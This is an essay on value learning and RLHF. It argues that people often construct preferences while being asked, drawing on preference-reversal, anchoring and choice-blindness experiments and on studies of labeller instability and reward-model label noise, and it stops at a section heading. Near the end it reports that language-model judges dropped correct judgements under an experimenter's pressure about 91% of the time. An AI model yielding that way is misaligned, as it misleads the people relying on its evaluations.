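# Learning human values when preferences form during deliberation

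## What is value learning, and what does it assume about the people it learns from?

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want so that AI systems can act on it. The evidence may be behaviour, such as the route a driver takes, or answers to questions, such as which of two chatbot replies a person prefers. Researchers need value learning because most useful tasks, such as answering someone's email, don't come with a score as an Atari game does. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attributed part of the difficulty to users often having only an implicit understanding of the task they want done. They proposed that a system learn what to achieve from the user and how to achieve it through its own training.

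Most of these methods assume that a person's preference exists before anyone asks about it. A preference here is one person's ranking of options, as shown in a choice or a statement. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that many preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them at least partly in response to the question.

Suppose Ana is setting up a care assistant, an AI system that watches over her elderly father's flat, and must tell it what to do when he falls. It can alert the relatives at once, ask him first whether he wants anyone told, or never alert anybody. If the set-up questions begin with injuries (has he broken a bone before, how long might he lie on the floor?), Ana picks "alert at once". If they begin with privacy (who gets to know what happens in his home, has he ever complained of being watched?), she picks "ask him first". Her father is the same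 man in both versions, and Ana cares about his safety and his privacy in both. Those two concerns are values, considerations that she treats as reasons to rank one option above another. The opening questions only affect which concern is on her mind when she ranks the options.

So what does Ana want? Value learning has a standard way of answering, and it starts from a model of choice.

### Inferring rewards from choices

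Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function gives each outcome a number. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) sets out the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. Two of its three algorithms require the agent's whole policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. The third needs only a finite sample of the agent's behaviour.

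Ng and Russell immediately found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if a function assigns zero to every outcome, any behaviour is optimal. They used a heuristic to choose among these functions, picking the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. How far IRL can ever identify a reward function is a larger question. In Ana's case, an IRL system would observe how often she rings her father and whether she tells her brother about a stumble, then look for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal.

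Real people do not behave optimally, so later work added noise. The commonest version is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options the formula comes to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards and β says how closely the person's choices follow them. At β = 0 she is tossing a coin. As β grows she picks the better option almost every time. Say that alerting at once is worth 2 to Ana, asking first is worth 1, and β is 1. She then picks "alert at once" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. With β at 3 the figure is 0.95.

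Value learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the assistant gives Ana the two-way choice twenty times and she says "alert at once" fourteen times. The best-fitting reward difference, multiplied by β, is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Her choices determine only this product, so a small difference with a large β would fit them as well as a large difference with a small β. The assistant concludes that Ana leans towards alerting and is a bit unreliable.

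But suppose that ten of the twenty questions came after talk of injuries, and Ana said "alert" all ten times, while the other ten came after talk of privacy, and she said it four times. The total is still fourteen out of twenty, and the fit is still 0.85. The formula has no variable for what Ana was thinking about, so it treats the six times she didn't say "alert" as errors. A designer could add that variable and fit a separate reward function for each context, but the assistant would then have two reward functions for Ana and would still need a reason to choose one to act on.

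Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list several advantages of the Boltzmann model in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. It is also the maximum-entropy distribution under certain constraints, roughly the one that assumes least beyond what the observer has seen. Even so, they want richer models, because people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways that random noise cannot capture. The axiom also may not hold in Ana's case. If seeing "never alert" on the list makes "ask him first" look like the sensible compromise, then the third option has changed the odds between the other two.

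### The same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbots learn from people mainly through stated comparisons, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers, assuming that a hidden reward lay behind each judgement and that the probability of choosing a clip depended exponentially on its reward.

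Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation. Each item i has a hidden positive strength p(i), and a judge prefers i to j with probability p(i)/(p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p(i) = exp(r(i)), divide top and bottom by exp(r(i)), and the result is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

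which is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. Only differences count: adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Lambert observes that fitting a reward model and doing IRL are the same problem at a high level, though the implementations have so little in common that people usually treat them as separate fields.

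Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned this into the recipe that later work took as its starting point. They began with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, and hired 40 contractors as labellers. The work had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
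2. Labellers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human watching. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

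The second step turns human judgement into a number. For each pair, the training penalty is −ln P(chosen over rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty across all pairs.

Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described what they had matched as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than "human values".

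RLHF is now one component of what developers call post-training. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. RLHF is still the main method for training on preferences. One popular variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Tan and colleagues point out that this variant also assumes that a reward function describes human preferences well.

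### Four assumptions about the person

RLHF assumes that the person has a preference. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists this first among the premises that RLHF inherited from older fields. The procedure can do little with someone who lacks a preference. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, if a contractor marked two clips as equally good, the researchers recorded an even split. If the contractor said the clips were impossible to compare, they left the pair out of the data. Dropping such pairs is reasonable when the clips show a robot, but for Ana, "I can't compare these" may be the most accurate answer. Tan and colleagues call such cases preferential gaps, and give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political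 freedom. Reward numbers cannot express a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Value learning assumes that the question captures the preference. Equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking, a requirement known as procedure invariance, and Ana violates it before she has finished the set-up. The answer format matters too. Labelling interfaces often let people say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Leike and colleagues also explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is plausible for a backflip, which a person can judge by comparing two clips, but Ana has to judge a rule for falls that have not happened yet, which is much harder.

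Value learning assumes that asking people about a preference does not change it. The training penalty is a sum over comparisons, so a person's thousandth answer counts as a report on the same reward function as the first. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, each contractor judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task, at three to five seconds per pair. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether labelling at that sort of volume shifts the labeller's preferences. Researchers have begun to measure how stable such judgements are in practice.

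If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of twenty-five answers is right about 98% of the time. This is why noisy labels can train a good model. Christiano and colleagues modeled such noise by assuming a constant 10% chance that the human responds at random. But the calculation assumes independent errors around one shared truth. Lambert and colleagues cite agreement between humans and reward models of roughly 60 to 75%, and the remaining disagreement could come from carelessness or from people wanting different things. More data corrects only for carelessness. It also doesn't help if all twenty-five answers followed the same questions about broken hips, because any influence those questions had would be common to all the answers. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences should count and considered only one agent serving one user.

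All four assumptions are reasonable for a large class of comparisons. Lambert gives the example of a raw language model that, when prompted about who was president of the United States in 2006, names George W. Bush and then rambles about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with full post-training answers in two sentences. People can choose between those responses without much thought. The early experiments were also well grounded because many of their tasks had a built-in score that the researchers could use to check what the system had learned. Lambert's contrasting example is a choice between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no score to check and no obviously right answer.

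What makes the easy cases easy, I would guess most labellers would agree, is that one option wins on everything the person cares about.

Alerting the relatives when Ana's father falls is better for both safety and privacy than alerting them whenever he sits down, and that ranking will stay the same whichever question comes first. The assumptions become harder to defend when a person's values conflict, as they do over the fall rule.

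### Noise, discovery, construction and change

Suppose Ana says "alert at once" on Monday and "ask him first" on Thursday. At least four different things could have happened:

- A noisy report of a fixed preference. Ana settled long ago on asking first, and on Monday she misread the screen.
- The discovery of a preference. Ana already ranked asking first on top but did not have the ranking to hand. When her mother was ill she hated how the news went round the family, and she decided then that she would never do that to a parent. Monday's questions did not bring it back to her. Thursday's did.
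- The construction of a preference. Ana had no ranking of these options before Monday. Each set of questions supplied her with considerations, and she made up her mind from what was in front of her.
- A lasting change in a preference. Monday's answer was accurate. On Wednesday her father told her how much he minds being watched, and she now ranks asking first on top, next month as well as this week and however anyone words the question.

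The two answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but further questions can help. If the difference is noise, Ana's answers will vary without a pattern when someone repeats the same question. A preference that she constructs on the spot tends to depend on the preceding topic, so swapping the topics should change it. A lasting change will remain after a delay and after the topics are swapped.

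Discovery looks much like construction from outside, because in both cases Ana hesitates, thinks, and arrives at a firm answer. The difference is that a discovered preference would have come out the same under other fair ways of prompting her, while a constructed one might not have. Researchers can test this on groups by assigning people at random to different prompts, but they can't run the same test on Ana alone, because she goes through her first questioning only once. A preference can also move from one category to another. A ranking that Ana constructs on Thursday may stick, so that by the next month she is simply recalling it.

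The assistant should respond differently in each case. With noise, it should ask again and average the answers. With discovery, it should help Ana remember and give more weight to her later answer. After a lasting change, it should drop the old answers. With construction, averaging produces a number that partly reflects the questionnaire. In the earlier example, half of the twenty questions followed talk of injuries, and the fitted difference was 0.85. Suppose the designer had instead put fifteen questions after talk of injuries and five after talk of privacy, and Ana had responded to each topic just as before. She would have said "alert at once" seventeen times, and the fitted difference would have been 1.73. The order of the questions would have about doubled her apparent preference for alerting.

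## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Ana is invented, but psychologists have been getting real people to contradict themselves in much the same way for over fifty years. The best-known experiments use gambles with exact odds and payoffs, so a vague question can't explain the contradiction.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. One pair was:

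- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet's expected value is $3.95 (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1), almost the same as the long shot's $3.94 (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2). About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

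By procedure invariance, someone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the bet she chose. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 then put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Hardly anyone made the opposite switch. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, they averaged about 3 whether or not they later reversed.

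Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether preference reversals could be noise around a fixed preference. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and misreports his preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Whatever the error rates are, the observed mix of answers determines p(1 − p), which came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in their three experiments. But p(1 − p) can never be larger than 0.25, so no value of p fits. The model gets closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5% of responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and 3.1% combined choosing the long shot with pricing the safe bet higher.

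In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to get people to be careful. Fourteen students were trained individually, played for real money on a roulette wheel, and heard their earlier answers read back before giving final ones. Eleven still reversed at least once. The researchers also released an interview with a student who chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 all three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

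Prices like these make him exploitable. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be down 150 points with no bet, and the cycle, called a money pump, could start again. Of the eleven students the experimenters interviewed, six changed something in their answers after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two still refused. One student said his valuation of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

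In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method to try to eliminate preference reversals, but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott even reported that money incentives made reversals stronger, though other economists have since questioned this. The two psychologists had found the same reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas.

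Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the reversal happens because the response scale changes how much weight people give each feature of a bet. A price is in dollars, so people start from the dollar prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and left out the loss. For the pair above, that shortcut gives $5.28 for the long shot and $3.96 for the safe bet, so anyone using it will price the long shot higher, regardless of which bet she would rather play. When people choose between the bets, they have no such starting number and can compare them feature by feature.

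Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more people could lose on the long shot compared with the safe bet, the more of them chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference in losses did not affect the prices of the two bets differently. The larger the ratio between the two prizes, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio had essentially no correlation with choices. This experiment also asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, which removed most of the overpricing of long shots and reduced the number of reversals but did not eliminate them.

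A value learner trained only on the choices would often give the safe bet a higher reward, and one trained only on the prices would do the opposite. Each could fit its own data well.

### Arbitrary prices that look orderly

People who make up a preference can be quite consistent about it afterwards, so looking for inconsistent answers may miss constructed preferences.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could be binding, so the students had a reason to be honest. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $55.64 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with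 $16.09 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

The students may not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues switched to an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. People heard the sound before saying how much money they would want to hear it again. Before naming a price, some also considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for about 60. Everyone wanted more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between a person's prices for different lengths did not depend on the opening offer. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of pricing.

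The order of the questions had a similar effect. In another version, with sounds of up to ten minutes, people who began with the shortest sound asked $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the longest. People who began with the longest asked $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest. Both groups sensibly asked more for the longest sound than for the shortest, but the first group asked nearly $2 more than the second for each.

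Ariely and colleagues think the first answer acts as a precedent, and that later answers are consistent with it because people remember it. They tested this against the possibility that people treat each offer as information. Forty-four students priced three different sounds after offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, or the same offers in reverse. By the third sound everyone had met all three offers, so people who treated them as information should have named the same price. Those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who started at 10 asked for 45, even though the first group had most recently been offered 10 cents and the second group 90.

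This complicates the use of consistency as a check on preference data. A reward function might fit a person's answers very well even though its overall scale depends on the number she happened to see first.

### People who defend a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment, according to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. The researchers call this failure to notice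 the swap "choice blindness". Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

People usually care little about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They gave participants a paper questionnaire about general principles and topics then in the news, and used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers participants had just given. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. The same group reports that the technique could shift voting intentions a week before a national election.

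Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference, since she may have trusted the paper over her memory. Her next choice is more informative.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had forty people go through the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. People repeated their choice 93.3% of the time without a swap, 56.6% after a swap, and 43.8% after a swap they had failed to detect. So after an undetected swap, they more often picked the face they had originally turned down. They also rated the rejected faces higher at the end, when they saw the photographs one at a time.

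Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more, but the standard evidence was flawed. Participants rated some items, chose between two they had rated similarly, and then rated everything again, giving the chosen item a higher rating than before. Chen and Risen pointed out that the choice might reveal a stable preference that the first rating had measured badly. They had people rate paintings twice and choose only afterwards. The ratings of the chosen and rejected paintings still moved apart, although the choice came too late to affect them.

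The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face the person believes she chose. Johansson and colleagues also tested whether people merely came to like a face they had looked at for longer. In a comparison group, participants held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. This group repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people whose faces had been swapped.

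Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception as an explanation, meaning that people work out what they like partly by observing what they chose, much as they would work out what somebody else likes. If so, people's beliefs about what they chose can change their preferences even when those beliefs are false. In later experiments on political attitudes, the change could last, and it was much larger when people had also given arguments for the answer that wasn't theirs.

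An independent group, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), wrote in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that choice blindness had been replicated in a variety of domains but that many questions remained open. The change in preference for faces appeared within a single session, so it doesn't show that people's tastes in faces changed permanently. Researchers can play a similar trick on people who label AI outputs, and even a short-lived change in those people's preferences could end up in the training data.

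### Answers made from whatever comes to mind

Some answers may have no preference behind them, not even one formed on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse reached this conclusion in 1964 by studying people who had answered the same survey questions more than once. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) recounts that on several political issues, people's answers months apart were so weakly related that they were essentially random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

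Averaging answers works for slips around a settled preference, but not for non-attitudes. If Ana has no view, averaging her answers still produces a number, and the assistant can't tell from that number alone that she has no view. One weakness in Converse's evidence is that a badly worded question could produce unstable answers from people with stable views.

Another political scientist, John Zaller, explained unstable answers in a way that falls between people having a fixed preference and having none. As Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, a person holds many considerations about an issue, some on each side, and answers from those that are salient at that moment, so the answer can change when different ones are salient.

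A toy example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose Ana knows ten reasons that bear on the fall rule, six for alerting the relatives at once and four for asking her father first. If she considered all ten and weighted them equally, she would choose to alert the relatives. But she considers only three and goes with the majority. If those three come to mind at random, she says "alert" two times in three. If the questionnaire has just reminded her of a privacy reason for asking first, and the other two come to mind at random, she says it 42% of the time. If it has instead reminded her of a safety reason for alerting, she says it 83% of the time. In all three cases, she has the same memories and reports her view accurately.

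In this version, Ana could fix the problem by taking longer and remembering more. Under query theory, more time might instead strengthen whichever side she considered first. The theory holds that people put questions to their memory one after another, and that the considerations they recall first crowd out later ones. If Ana starts with what could go wrong on the bathroom floor, more thinking may mostly bring up other things that could go wrong there. Starting with how her father feels about being watched would have the opposite effect.

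In 1995, Slovic brought together the psychological evidence for what he called the construction of preference. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his position, people build a preference when they need one, from whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already have.

That general claim about people probably isn't equally true of every question. In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range from people who have a ready answer to any question to people who have only basic values and must derive everything else from them. Ana is near the latter end when she encounters the fall rule, because she has never had to say how much of her father's privacy she would give up for his safety.

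The best way to ask a question depends on how much of an answer the person already has. A clear, neutral question with no further prompting suits someone who has an answer ready. It may not suit someone who has to work one out, because a quick response will reflect whichever line of reasoning she happened to follow first. Some researchers therefore design elicitation to help people form a preference, which carries its own risks.

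### The case for stable preferences

Charles Plott, who had tried to get rid of preference reversals, argued for the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people do have stable preferences and uncover them through experience. On this view, the students in these experiments were beginners at an unusual task, so their first answers are weak evidence of what they would want once they had practice, feedback and something at stake.

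There is decent evidence that people have preferences before they are asked. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, designed experiments to separate the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets. According to Collins and James, these experiments reduced how often reversals occur. After repetition and feedback, some experiments have found reversals about equally often in both directions. Noise around a stable preference would produce roughly this pattern, which is very different from the lopsided one found in 1971.

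But people can settle on an answer without having discovered anything. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in small auctions to be paid for listening to the unpleasant sound. Within each group, the bids moved closer together over nine rounds. But groups that had begun with a hypothetical offer of 10 cents did not approach the groups that had begun with a dollar. The payment per sound averaged 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. The bidders could see one another's bids, and everyone in the room had started from the same arbitrary number. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions also adjusted their bids in response to the market price.

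A better test of discovery would be whether people who start with different valuations end up with similar ones, and in the experiments with sounds they did not. A defender of Plott could fairly reply that nine rounds is very little experience compared with years of buying groceries. The anchoring results are also less certain than they seemed in 2003. Replications have had mixed results, and some found much smaller effects or none, so a social security number is unlikely to triple what people will pay for a keyboard.

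Itamar Simonson argues for inherent preferences. People may be disposed to like some things and dislike others before anyone asks, even if they cannot put a price on them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* contains some of the best evidence for this. After one of the pricing experiments, participants ranked the sound they had priced against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or running out of toothpaste at night. Their social security numbers had changed the price they asked for, but not the sound's place in this ranking. So people mostly constructed the conversion of their dislike into dollars, and the dislike itself may well have existed before they were asked.

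I think this is a real limit on the constructed view, because evidence that a price is arbitrary is not evidence that the liking behind it is. Still, inherent preferences can't explain everything. In the choice blindness experiments, people were looking at both faces and only had to say which they liked more, yet a false belief about their earlier choice was enough to change their answer. Johansson and colleagues add that anyone who denies that these participants had preferences in the first place will have to deny a great many other preferences too. In the moral survey, participants detected about 50% of the reversals, and it seems unlikely that half of the people asked had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

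Relying on experience to reveal a preference also has a practical problem, because it takes repeated choices whose results the person feels. Shoppers have that with coffee, but Ana might face a serious fall only once or twice, and she will never find out how the other rule would have gone. Even if she has a stable preference about the fall rule, she has to set up the assistant before she can discover it.

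### Which questions produce constructed answers

People seem to have preferences before they are asked when one option is better in every respect, when the options are familiar, or when they have made the same choice many times and experienced the results. Ghafouri and colleagues give similar conditions for trusting annotators' answers in RLHF: the annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their views persist, and the interface records those views without distorting them.

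People are likely to construct a preference during questioning when they must trade one value against another and have no settled way to weigh them. The safe bet and the long shot were hard to rank because one had better odds and the other a bigger prize, and each way of asking drew attention to a different feature. The same is true when people must answer on an unfamiliar scale, such as dollars for a minute of noise. Ratings of "harmfulness" out of 100 seem to have the same problem. Construction is also more likely when the starting preference is weak. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the research on how choices change preferences and concludes that they do so most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with.

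A person can feel strongly about a subject without having worked out what she thinks of a specific case. The moral questionnaire covered subjects that people argue about in earnest, and most participants still missed a reversal. Ghafouri and colleagues list political neutrality, controversial advice and emotional support among the subjects that are hard for annotators, and these are also subjects on which AI developers most want to know what people think.

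One person can be at both ends of Fischhoff's range in the same conversation. Ana already wants her father to get help after a bad fall, but she has to construct a preference about whether his children should be told of a minor fall before he has agreed to that. The assistant's set-up screen presents both questions in the same format.

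## How stable are the human judgements used to train AI systems?

Preference datasets usually hold one answer per person per question, so they can't show whether that person would answer the same way next week. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants more than once to decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

### Asking the same question up to ten times

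Each patient in the study was a list of eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time to make the pairs harder to recognise. More than 1,400 people took part, but the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

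Response stability is the fraction of times a participant gave her more common answer to a repeated pair. If she saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times, her response stability is 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the ten answers would depart from her usual answer about 38% of the time. This figure is below 50% because whichever answer comes up more often counts as her usual one. So guessing can't account for most of these judgements.

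People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more when the features were split between the two patients. They also changed their answers more when they took longer or considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. These results don't really establish that, because a fixed preference with Boltzmann noise would produce much the same pattern, with people wavering most when the two patients score nearly the same.

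The way people weighed the features provides better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then used the models from different sessions to predict the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between these predictions, corrected for chance. For example, if two models make the same prediction for 80% of pairs and would do so for 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. It fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12, which suggests that some people changed how they decide. Models fitted to only 60 choices are imprecise, so two of them would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed, but this imprecision should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. The change was small, though the study lasted little more than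 a week.

### Several kinds of change

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both.

The people with stable answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Perhaps they were tired and took a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide. Or perhaps they began with a complicated rule and worked out what they cared about as they went, which would make the later answers the better guide. The researchers raise both possibilities and say that it's impossible to tell which is right from choices alone.

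Another 55 people changed their answers often but weighed the features in much the same way throughout. They used many features, so they may have found the options in each choice close. The 153 people who often changed both their answers and their weightings used the most features. They also answered faster than the 55, so careful rethinking is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. With a model trained on each participant's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who gives her usual answer only 80% of the time will be wrong 20% of the time. But in three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse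 as the training answers got older, which noise around a fixed preference would not cause.

### Annotators who justify the response they rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method of the choice blindness experiments to an ordinary RLHF task. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one in each pair. For some pairs, the next page showed the response they had chosen and asked for their reasons. For four of the 20, it instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

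A missed swap is weak evidence that someone had no preference. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons participants gave fitted the response they had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. One person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was only in the response she could no longer see. The reasons fitted the swapped response in 42 cases, and in another 71 they were too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it"). Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since nine participants who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

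The swaps did not corrupt any training labels either, because a real platform would have stored each choice before the swap. The result matters more if a company asks annotators to review their earlier answers, since they might approve labels that a software error had reversed. It would also matter if believing they had picked the other response changed annotators' later judgements, as happened with photographs of faces. Wu did not ask annotators to judge the pairs again, so nobody knows yet whether this happens with chatbot responses.

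Language models used in place of human annotators have a different problem, which is that they often change their judgements under pressure. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. When the experimenter calmly told them they had made a choice they hadn't, nine corrected the mistake almost every time. But when the experimenter said that the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

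### Why accuracy hardly falls when labels are wrong

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset released by the AI developer Anthropic, then trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion.

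Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scores the preferred response higher. The small model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, the share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The gap has more than halved, but A still scores higher, so the reward model still counts as correct on this pair. A stays ahead as long as fewer than 50% of the labels are randomly reversed.

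Real training data is limited, so reversals also cause mistakes on close pairs. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed because these differences corrected nearly as many errors as they introduced.

The damage was easier to see when Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers and then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but this would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight.

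The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly eliminated the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because people waver most on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas an annotator with no view would get about half of the close pairs "wrong", so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm.

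Random reversals are a good test of whether accuracy can hide careless mistakes, but a poor model of constructed preferences, which often shift in one direction. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. If 20% of all labels are reversed at random, A still wins with 56%. If instead the wording leads a fifth of A's supporters to pick B and affects no one else, A drops to 48% and loses, although only 12% of the labels have changed.

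Test accuracy may not reveal this kind of change. Wu left the test labels unchanged, but a company would normally collect its training and test labels with the same questions, so a reward model that had learned the effect of the wording would still score well. Reversing labels at random also assumes that there was a correct label to begin with, and an annotator who made up her mind on the spot may never have had one.

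### Sorting answers by what lies behind them

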